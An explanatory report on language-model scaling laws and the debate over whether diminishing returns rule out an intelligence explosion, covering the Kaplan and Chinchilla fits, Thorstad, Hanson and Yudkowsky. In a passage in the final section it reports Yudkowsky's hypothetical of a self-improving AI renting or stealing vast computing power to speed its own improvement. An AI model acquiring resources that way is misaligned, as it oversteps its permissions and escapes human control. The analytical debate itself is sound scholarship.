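# Scaling laws and diminishing returns in the debate over an intelligence explosion

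## Training loss, computing power and the power law between them

An intelligence explosion is a hypothesised burst of growth in machine intelligence, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones still. A long-standing economic objection is that each further gain in intelligence may require more resources than the last, in which case growth would peter out instead of compounding. For decades, there was little measurement to support either the objection or the replies to it. Around 2020, researchers showed that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computing power to train it. These curves are called neural scaling laws. They are very regular but also very flat, so either side can cite them as evidence.

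### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the long first phase of training, the model goes through an enormous body of text and at every point assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network) to raise the probability of the token that did come next.

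The loss measures how well a model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its loss on the next token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". A model that gave "chocolate" a probability of 20% has a loss of about 1.6, one that gave it 50% has a loss of about 0.7, and one that was certain has a loss of zero. The model's overall loss is the average over many tokens of text it has not seen before, measured in nats. It is also called "cross-entropy loss" or "log-perplexity". Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.94 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 7, which means the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

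Some of that uncertainty cannot be removed. A writer may follow "I really like" with "chocolate" or "jazz", and no model can predict which with certainty. The part of the loss that comes from this unpredictability is called the irreducible loss, and the rest is the reducible loss.

Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the varied techniques in a modern AI system mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a next-token predictor on a very large corpus.

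Loss falls with computing power according to a power law, y = a·x^(−α), where y is loss and x is computing power. Multiplying x by a given factor reduces y by the same fraction anywhere on the curve, and the scaling exponent α determines how large that fraction is. On ordinary axes, the curve falls steeply at first and then runs nearly flat. Taking logarithms gives log y = log a − α·log x, so on log-log axes, where each step multiplies by ten, the same relation is a straight line with slope −α. Both plots are correct, but data that look like a plateau on ordinary axes look like steady progress on log-log axes.

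### The fits of 2020 and 2022

The power law for language models owes its fame to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a team based mostly at OpenAI. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. The training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, in portions from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. At a given size, the shape of the network (deep and narrow, or shallow and wide) made only a few percent of difference to the loss. Size, data and compute made nearly all of it. The team fitted one formula for each of these, on the assumption that the other two were not the bottleneck:

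- L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076, for a model of N parameters
- L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095, for a dataset of D tokens
- L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050, for training compute C, divided in the best way between a larger model and more data

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. The last formula measures it in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The formula held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. The large constants depend on how the software splits text into tokens and have no deeper meaning.

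Kaplan and colleagues use the phrase "diminishing returns" in two senses, which are easy to confuse. In the first, progress stalls when developers enlarge only the model or only the dataset, and they can avoid this by enlarging both. The second, "diminishing returns with increasing scale", occurs even when everything grows in step, because the relations are power laws, and it is unavoidable for as long as those laws hold.

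Kaplan and colleagues did not expect the power law to hold forever. Each of the three formulas implies that loss can get arbitrarily close to zero, which is impossible because language is partly unpredictable. The formulas also contradict each other starting somewhere around 10⁴ petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, where the compute formula gives a lower loss than the data formula allows for the amount of text such a run would use. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that this point, at about 1.7 nats per token, might roughly mark the irreducible loss of natural language, though they thought their numbers for it could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

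Two years later a group at DeepMind put the floor into the formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the irreducible loss. The term A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for having trained on only D tokens. One can read off why growing a single input disappoints: however many tokens developers add, A/N^α stays where it was.

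For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and the dataset 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, which developers normally lower over the course of a run. The 2020 study had used one schedule for all its runs. The loss partway through a schedule is higher than the final loss of a run planned for that length, so the study made shorter training look worse than it is. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their recipe by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a large range of tasks,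 including by more than seven points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The 2022 formula became known as the Chinchilla law.

The constants published in the Chinchilla paper turned out to be wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from a figure in the Chinchilla paper, converting the colour of each dot back into a loss. The published formula fitted these points badly. It also implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had used 20. The Chinchilla paper's confidence interval on one coefficient was so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

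There were two causes. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflated the data term by about 13% at a typical dataset size. More seriously, the fitting software stopped before it reached the best fit because the original team had averaged the errors instead of summing them, as they later confirmed. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. It restores the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, in agreement with the two other methods that Hoffmann and colleagues had used.

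### The price of a lower loss

With the 2020 exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is an 11% cut. Three successive tenfold increases take a model's loss from 3.00 nats to 2.67, 2.38 and then 2.12. The gains shrink slowly (0.33, 0.29, 0.26), but each requires ten times as much compute as the one before. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute.

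The Chinchilla law has no compute term, so relating loss to compute takes one more step. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND. Two of these are for the forward pass, which produces the prediction, and about four are for the backward pass, which works out the adjustments. Loss is lowest for a given C when N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D grows as C^(α/(α+β)). Both penalty terms in the formula then fall at the same rate, as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The original constants give an exponent of 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154, so halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90, times as much compute. With the corrected constants, it takes about 49 times as much.

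| Fit | Irreducible loss (nats) | Exponent on compute | Cut in the rest of the loss from 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | none in the formula | 0.050 | 11% | about 1,000,000 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.154 | 30% | about 90 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.178 | 34% | about 49 times |

The rows count different things, so they don't show that scaling takes ten thousand times less compute than people thought in 2020. With Chinchilla's own size and data, the original 2022 formula gives a loss of about 1.94 nats, of which 1.69 is irreducible and 0.25 reducible. Ninety times the compute would halve the reducible part, which would lower the total by 6%, to about 1.81. No amount of compute could halve the total, because 0.97 is less than the irreducible loss.

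The exponents also conflict less than they appear to. If the total loss is about 2.5 nats and the floor is 1.69, about a third of the loss is reducible. An exponent of 0.154 acting on that third has roughly the same effect on the total loss as an exponent of 0.05 acting on all of it. The largest models in the 2020 study had losses near 2.5 nats. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different text and split it into tokens differently, but it shows how a curve with a floor can look like a shallower curve without one over a limited range.

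Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the reducible part of the loss, its distance from the floor, would be a more meaningful measure than the total. They imagine appending a string of random tokens to every passage. Since nobody can predict random tokens, the average loss goes up by a constant and halving the total becomes much harder, yet the model is exactly as good as it was. They also suggest that even a small reduction in the reducible part might bring a large improvement in quality.

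Nobody observes the floor, E, directly. Researchers estimate it in the same fit as the other constants, and the two Chinchilla fits put it 0.12 nats apart. That gap is large compared with Chinchilla's reducible loss, which is 0.25 nats under the original constants and 0.16 under the corrected ones. A statement such as "this model has removed half of its reducible loss" is therefore only as accurate as the estimate of E it relies on.

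### How firm the numbers are

Practitioners still rely on the Chinchilla law, and the most thorough recent check supports them. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper differ by up to 15.2% from those calculated from the architectures it describes. They refitted the law under three interpretations of the counts, and neither the constants nor the ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter changed meaningfully.

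Next they deliberately distorted the parameter counts to test how much error the law could tolerate. Multiplying every count by the same factor did not change the exponents. Adding the same number to every count, or subtracting it, moved α to values between 0.20 and 0.48. With β held at its corrected value, halving the reducible loss would take about 220 times as much compute at the lowest α and about 28 times as much at the highest. These distortions were extreme, with the largest nearly equal to the size of the smallest model in the study, but a milder version has happened in practice. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, the table that turns tokens into numbers, which make up a large share of the total in small models. Later researchers, cited by Schaeffer and colleagues, found that this omission explains part of the gap between the 2020 and 2022 results.

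Other recent work casts more doubt on the exponents than on the general pattern. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that even on Chinchilla's data, the best-fitting constants depend noticeably on which part of the data one fits. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns against reading "law" as physicists do, since the exponent can change with how developers prepare the data, and the formula itself may be partly an artefact of the fitting. There are theories of why power laws appear, but none is settled. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that with careful tuning the laws already appear in models of a few million parameters, though it advises care in extrapolating from them.

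The smooth decline in training loss as computing power increases is about as well established as anything in the study of language models, but the exact exponent is much less certain. This uncertainty hardly affects the choice of size for the next model, but it matters a lot for forecasts that extend the trend over another five or six orders of magnitude, because the effect of a small error in the slope grows with the length of the extrapolation.

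### Three curves that share a name

All of this concerns the relation between compute and loss. In this report, "training returns" means how much the loss falls for a given increase in compute, parameters or data. In arguments about an intelligence explosion, "diminishing returns" can equally refer to two other relations, and people often switch between the three without saying so.

The power law doesn't specify how a fall in loss translates into ability. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, in units called nats, and the law doesn't give the number of nats that separate a model that fails at a task from one that succeeds. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that a smooth fall in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in capability. Attempts to plot the relationship between loss and ability for particular tasks have had mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for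 Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that the trend for the same task, with the same training text, can look dramatically different when another detail of the experiment changes.

Ability can also rise while pretraining loss stays the same, because developers train models further after pretraining, for instance by rewarding correct answers. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure this effect in November 2026 on models whose parameters anyone can download. The measure of ability was the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research institute Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. Among models with the same pretraining loss, the score rose over time at 52% of the pace of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this figure applies to the leading closed models. If it is even roughly right for them, a complete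 halt in pretraining progress would slow the growth of ability but not stop it.

The remaining relation is between research effort and better methods. The research return is how much more efficient AI methods become for a given amount of research. Chinchilla is a small example of such a gain. It used as much training compute as Gopher but performed better because researchers had worked out how to divide that compute between model size and training data. Nobody could have used exponents fitted to existing models to predict how much effort that discovery would take, or how much the next one will.

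Better methods can change the compute curve in two ways. Some reduce the compute needed for training by the same factor at every scale, which shifts the line sideways on log-log axes without changing its slope. Others change the slope. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, the older type of network that they displaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The exponent therefore depends on the method as well as the text, and holding it fixed in a forecast means assuming that nobody will find a method with a steeper line.

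A finding about one of these relations therefore does not settle the others. Additional compute may reduce loss by less and less while each small drop in loss still brings a large gain in ability. Research may become harder even if the power law between compute and loss continues to hold, and it may also lower loss faster than spending alone would.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 of its models, measured on held-out text from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The plot shows loss against date rather than training compute, so the faster fall does not show that the power law has stopped flattening. Larger budgets, better methods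 or a training mix with more code would each steepen the line, even if the exponent stayed the same. Raschka welcomed the figures as evidence that pretraining has not plateaued, but would like to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis.

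## The objection that diminishing returns rule out an intelligence explosion

The objection is older than neural scaling laws and responds to an argument the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", he wrote, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

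### The missing premise

Good's argument gives a reason to expect each machine to design a better one, but not to expect improvements of any particular size. Suppose intelligence could be measured on an agreed scale and each machine designed a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. Intelligence would double about every seven generations, indefinitely. Now suppose the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine still designs a better one, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point. If the gains shrink more slowly, with the second gain a half of 10%, the third a third and the fourth a quarter, intelligence grows without limit but takes more than 600 generations to double.

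In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers stated a premise, the proportionality thesis, that would exclude these disappointing cases. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers recognised diminishing returns as an obstacle, because the thesis fails if each increase in intelligence adds less to design ability than the last. He thought the opposite more likely, and that a 10% increase could well produce breakthroughs that made the next gain much larger than 10%. As evidence, he suggested that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing of importance.

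Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that the Turing example is a single observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. The growth rate at one point on a curve is poor evidence about the rest of the curve. The example also substitutes design ability for intelligence. Some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was and could not have designed a computer, and it isn't obvious that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was small. These objections leave the proportionality thesis without support, but to refute it, sceptics need evidence that returns to research do fall.

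### What Hanson said about returns

Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects a self-improving AI to gain power very quickly, once called the economist Robin Hanson by far the strongest critic of a localised intelligence explosion. The two debated the subject in 2008 on the blog they then shared. They published the posts and the transcript of a live 2011 debate as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), using "foom" to mean a sudden takeoff.

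Hanson opened with a thought experiment about tools that improve one another, as when A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. An imaginary company, UberTool, believes it has found an especially good set of such tools. It asks a venture capitalist for millions to fund a rapid burst of mutual improvement, and it plans to keep the main gains to itself until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that such bursts usually end quickly, and that only three in human history (the arrival of humans, farming and industry) have changed the growth rate of the world economy in a large and lasting way.

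The nearest real case Hanson knew of was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools, and in the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

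Hanson's most direct remark on diminishing returns came near the end of the 2008 debate, when he pointed out that a model in which two things speed each other up can easily produce growth to infinity if it leaves out everything else, including diminishing returns. In real economies, he argued, dozens of factors interact, and the result is usually exponential growth with rare jumps to a faster rate. An explosion would require the feedback loop between the two things to be much stronger than all the effects that damp it. To Hanson, the scenario in dispute seemed to require about twenty orders of magnitude of growth, or some sixty doublings, within a week or so, though Yudkowsky disowned those figures.

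Hanson's claim about research returns is fairly mild. He treated diminishing returns as one of several damping effects, and did not estimate their size or say that they must end growth. Yudkowsky said in the debate that people often put a harsher version to him, in which a system might need exponentially more self-rewriting for each linear improvement.

Hanson mainly disputed the idea that one small project could outgrow everyone else. In 2011 he said the dispute was about how local the change would be at first, not how fast it might eventually become. He thought it quite likely that smart machines would make the whole economy grow much faster. An economist writing at Econlib (2013) agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places, but was surprised that Hanson considered superintelligence plausible at all.

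He did offer one example of self-improvement that slowed and then stopped: Eurisko, a self-modifying program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. Lenat concluded that Eurisko had too little knowledge to keep finding improvements, and Hanson agreed. The example fits diminishing returns, but it also fits Lenat's explanation that the program lacked one input, which developers could in principle supply.

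In 2014 Hanson responded on Overcoming Bias to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He accepted that better software might make it easier to write still better software, but argued that if this feedback helps everyone's software about equally, it gives no single project an advantage over the rest of the world. He also thought that a broadly capable system needs thousands of good modules, far more than one project could improve by itself. His later book *Age of Em* lists fifteen arguments against a local explosion, which Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. A few concern research, such as the claims that new AI architectures are increasingly rare and that intelligence is not vastly more productive in research than in other work. None of the fifteen is a general law that returns diminish until progress stops, but others have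 argued for one.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves came closer to this objection in their 2011 article "The Singularity Isn't Near". They were answering the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to surpass all human abilities by about 2045. Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" implied that the 21st century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate current when he wrote.

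Allen and Greaves described an opposing force, the "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in Kling's *The Complexity Brake*, they argued that scientists who go deeper into a natural system typically need increasingly specialised knowledge and have to extend their theories in increasingly complex ways. They gave the example of the brain, writing that understanding its structure "is getting harder as we learn more" (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011).

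AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists the further premises needed for the complexity brake to matter for AI. Human-level AI needs suitable software as well as fast hardware. To get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. Neuroscience would have to accelerate massively to reach a detailed understanding by 2045, and the brake makes that unlikely.

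Like Hanson, Allen and Greaves were talking about research returns, in their case how much understanding a year of science produces. Their application of this idea to AI has held up poorly, because developers built today's language models by training networks on enormous amounts of text, without a detailed theory of human cognition, so slow progress in neuroscience did not hold them back. This does not refute the general observation that knowledge becomes harder to gain as a field matures. That observation is also an argument for delay, since in the extract given in *Existential risk from AI*, Allen and Greaves suppose that a singularity "might one day occur" but expect it to take a very long time.

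### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad turned these scattered doubts into a systematic argument. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes that their intelligence would then grow as fast as an explosion requires. Advocates usually have in mind a machine several orders of magnitude more intelligent than a person. At 2% growth a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty. Most models of an explosion therefore use hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

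Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and he argues that a past trend isn't enough. World population grew exponentially or faster for much of the 20th century, and a well-known 1960 model projected that it would become infinite in 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

His main reason to expect a slowdown is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of pharmaceutical research produced more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%.

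The example closest to AI is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues studied it in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). The doublings continued from 1971 to 2014, but Thorstad reports that research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of 18 over that period. Productivity declined by almost 7% a year, so by the end the industry needed about 18 times the research effort of the early 1970s to achieve the same doubling.

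These figures depend on what counts as a fixed amount of progress. Bloom and colleagues count a doubling, which is a percentage gain. A leading chip had 3,500 transistors in 1972, so doubling that number would add 3,500. The doubling that reached 114 billion in 2022 added 57 billion. Productivity measured in transistors added per researcher rose enormously. The percentage measure is still the right one for testing the proportionality thesis, which is about proportionate gains. But "ideas are getting harder to find" here means that constant exponential growth takes more and more people, and the field's total output was still rising.

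Thorstad allows that AI systems doing research might partly escape this pattern. Human research productivity falls partly because each new generation has more to learn before it reaches the frontier, and machines are good at storing knowledge. But he argues that fishing-out, the depletion of easy discoveries, would still affect AI systems because any sensible researcher, human or artificial, tends to make the easier discoveries first.

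### Bottlenecks, and the gap between hardware and ability

Thorstad also argues that the slowest part of the process limits how quickly AI can improve. If developers can speed up the steps that take nine-tenths of a program's running time, but not the rest, the program can never become more than ten times faster. Making those steps ten times faster makes the whole program 5.3 times faster, and making them a hundred times faster makes it only 9.2 times faster. Improving AI involves building factories, mining materials and generating electricity, and Thorstad doubts that anyone could make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. Physics also limits progress, since the smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as a typical atom.

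A software engineer's essay, *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, applies similar arithmetic to research staff. Automating half the tasks in AI research is loosely like doubling the number of researchers, and automating 90% is like having ten times as many. Once AI can do every task, the number of chips available to run it limits the workforce, which the engineer guesses would grow a hundredfold. That workforce would still have to share a limited supply of computing power for experiments. The engineer expects progress to speed up noticeably, perhaps doubling for several years, without exploding.

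Bottlenecks of this kind limit the speed-up, but the limit may be high. A tenfold acceleration would fit a decade of AI research into a year. People living through it might not care that it falls short of an explosion in Thorstad's sense, which means growth sustained over many orders of magnitude.

Thorstad's remaining argument is that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would now be about 33 million times as intelligent as in 1972, which he finds hard to believe. He also cites a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues covering chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance.

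This argument combines two of the curves described earlier, from compute to loss and from loss to ability, and its result depends heavily on the units used to measure ability. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, a scale on which a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points a decade improves linearly in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow about tenfold every decade. By contrast, the accuracy of weather forecasts cannot grow exponentially for long because it cannot exceed 100%. Thorstad anticipates part of this objection and invites opponents to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially. One candidate now is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a stated success rate.

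In a footnote, Thorstad also cites the scaling laws, arguing that a power law falls short of hyperbolic growth and even of the proportionality that Chalmers needs. The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because a loss with a floor could never follow a hyperbolic curve. Moreover, Chalmers's thesis relates intelligence to design ability, so it would remain open even if everyone agreed on how many resources a lower loss requires. Thorstad's point that the laws allow a single input to become a bottleneck is stronger.

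### Slower growth or no growth

None of these sceptics claims that diminishing returns make an intelligence explosion impossible. Hanson put the chance of one AI suddenly becoming overwhelmingly powerful at below 1%, according to a summary in Hanson and Yudkowsky. Thorstad argues for low confidence until proponents have met their burden of proof. This restraint is sensible because falling research productivity does not by itself stop growth.

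A formula from Bostrom's book shows why. The rate at which intelligence grows equals optimisation power (the design effort that goes into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (the effort that each unit of improvement takes). Bostrom supposes that an AI does its own design work and that its optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, I. Whether growth accelerates then depends on how recalcitrance changes as I rises.

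| Recalcitrance as intelligence (I) rises | Rate of growth is proportional to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | I² | Infinite intelligence at a finite date |
| Stays constant | I | Exponential growth |
| Rises as √I | √I | Growth with the square of time |
| Rises as I | a constant | Linear growth |
| Rises as I² | 1/I | Growth with the square root of time |

Bostrom's explosive case is in the top row. He supported it by supposing that computing capacity had doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies, with good reason, that effort on chips was far from constant and that the record points to rising recalcitrance. That would put AI in one of the lower three rows, where growth never stops but doesn't become explosive. Growth would stop only if recalcitrance became infinite at some finite level of intelligence, and a gradual rise in recalcitrance is not evidence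 that this would happen.

The semiconductor figures therefore show that effort had to keep growing. This seriously limits human research, because the extra effort came from more people and more money, and neither can grow faster than the economy forever. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* uses this limit to propose a practical test: if AI progress continues only because research spending grows exponentially, that counts against a takeoff, since spending must eventually level off.

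In an intelligence explosion, though, the additional effort is supposed to come from the AI systems themselves. For chips, research effort rose 18-fold over about 21 doublings, so each doubling took roughly 14% more effort than the one before. If each doubling of a machine's ability let it do 14% more research in a given time, progress would continue at the same pace. A smaller gain would slow progress, and a larger one would accelerate it. Yudkowsky's reply to the sceptics starts from the fact that a self-improving system changes the researcher along with the problem.

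Thorstad warns that even a slight decline in productivity becomes very large over many cycles, and the same figure supports this. After the sixty doublings that Hanson mentioned, the next one would take about 3,200 times as much effort as the first. By then, however, the machine doing the work would be about 10¹⁸ times as capable as at the start. Whether the 3,200-fold increase would be crippling or trivial depends on how much additional research each gain in ability makes possible. Bloom and colleagues measured what happens when an industry hires more human researchers, so their data can't be used to estimate that quantity.

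## The reply that a self-improving system can outrun diminishing returns

Yudkowsky argued that growth curves produced by human researchers, whose abilities barely change from one decade to the next, are a poor guide to a system that improves itself. He thought such a system would almost certainly either stall or improve very rapidly.

### A loop that fades or runs away

Yudkowsky set out the argument in a 2008 blog post, *Hard Takeoff*, with an example about bonds. An investor who buys bonds once and spends the interest collects the same sum every year, so the total collected grows linearly with time, y = m·t. An investor who puts the interest into more of the same bonds earns at a rate proportional to the total so far, dy/dt = m·y, so the total grows exponentially. In another post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he wrote that a person with a salary and one bond paying $500 a year does not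 yet have a strong feedback loop, since both keep paying at a constant rate.

His argument about AI has roughly these steps:

1. Until now, progress has come from optimisers that stay about the same, such as natural selection and human brains, and its curves have been fairly smooth.
2. A self-improving AI gets better at a speed that depends on its own ability, so each gain feeds into the next.
3. A loop like this magnifies small differences. If each round of improvement yields slightly too little to fund an equal round, later rounds shrink. If it yields slightly too much, they grow.
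4. Steady, gentle growth therefore requires returns to diminish at almost exactly the rate at which the AI improves, through every change of hardware and method.
5. Nobody knows of anything that would hold the two rates together, so such a match is unlikely.

It follows that the loop will either peter out quickly or run away. Yudkowsky called the gentle path between the two a keyhole.

These steps don't establish which of the two will happen. Yudkowsky expected the runaway case because he saw no sign that returns run out near the human level. He argued that evolution had not needed exponentially more time, or exponentially larger brains, for each step from early hominids to modern humans. He granted that physics must set some limit, but thought a limit far above the human brain would come too late to matter.

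He also argued that an AI could escape a period of slow improvement without a clever idea. An AI might be improving so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. If it then rented or stole 10,000 times as much computing power, and this made it only ten times faster at improving itself, the changes would take five years. Each later improvement would also run on the larger hardware, where it would be worth more. Steeply diminishing returns on one input are therefore compatible with a large acceleration, provided the input is cheap and available in bulk.

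Yudkowsky refused to estimate how fast self-improvement would go, because real development would include bottlenecks, lucky finds and sudden insights, and the loop would amplify all of them. A commenter replied that someone who can't do the calculation can't know that the gentle path is unlikely either. Yudkowsky answered that predicting an asteroid's exact path is a different problem from estimating the size of the region it must pass through to hit Earth. The distinction is fair in principle, but astronomers can turn the size of that region into a probability because they have measured the orbit, and Yudkowsky had no comparable measurements of returns to intelligence.

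Another commenter pointed out that dy/dt = m·y gives smooth exponential growth whatever the value of m. So the bond example, Yudkowsky's own illustration of a closed loop, does not need a finely tuned rate of return to grow smoothly. *Why AI may not foom*, an early attempt to write the debate out as equations, likewise reads Chalmers's proportionality thesis as exponential growth, although its script for a different model produced extremely sharp takeoffs under a variety of settings. Growth stalls or explodes only if the rate of return itself changes as the system improves, so the argument depends on how that rate changes.

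### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, named this quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment". It is what a system gains when it uses its thinking to make itself larger, faster or better designed, and then uses the improved thinking to do the same again.

He introduced the idea with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on the multiplication factor, k, which is the average number of neutrons produced by the fissions that one neutron causes. A chain reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. On 2 December Fermi had a neutron-absorbing rod drawn out in stages. At each stage the neutron level rose and then settled, until k reached 1.0006 and the level began doubling every two minutes. Fermi shut the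 pile down after 28 minutes.

The growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late, from the decay of fission products. Counting only the prompt neutrons, k was 0.9946. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the length of a cycle matters as much as the return on it. Yudkowsky thought that chip factories and laboratory equipment might slow growth as the delayed neutrons did, while an AI that rewrites its own software could reinvest at once. An investment that returns 0.1% an hour, reinvested hourly, grows more than 6,000-fold in a year, far more than one that returns a hundredfold in a year.

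He said explicitly that he was not arguing by analogy, since uranium isn't intelligent. The pile served to separate three positions:

- **k well below 1, the "fizzle".** Most problems require exponentially more computing for a linear gain, so reinvestment adds almost nothing. If returns go as the logarithm to base 10, 1,000 units of work yield 3, and adding those 3 to the next round raises the yield to only 3.001.
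- **k slightly above 1, the "combustion".** AI joins an economy that already grows by reinvesting its discoveries, and growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
- **Prompt k well above 1, the "explosion".** An AI finds large improvements in its own software, or acquires existing hardware, and reinvests them with little delay.

### Chess programs and computer chips

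Computer chess supplied evidence for the fizzle. If the program stays the same, exponentially more computing power yields only linearly deeper search and a roughly linear rise in Elo rating. But programmers had also been improving the programs. Yudkowsky compared Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, with Deep Rybka 3, a later program for an ordinary desktop processor. Deep Blue was rated around 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations a second, while Rybka was rated 3,202 and ran at 2.4 billion. Those ratings give Rybka an expected score of about 95% against Deep Blue, with a fifth of the computing power.

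Yudkowsky had explained in the 2008 post that Deep Blue searched the raw tree of possible moves, whereas Kasparov had learned regularities that made most of the tree irrelevant. A commenter had observed that people seem to gain chess rank in proportion to the time they spend studying. Yudkowsky concluded that the logarithmic curve is a feature of brute-force search, and that a better method can have a different curve.

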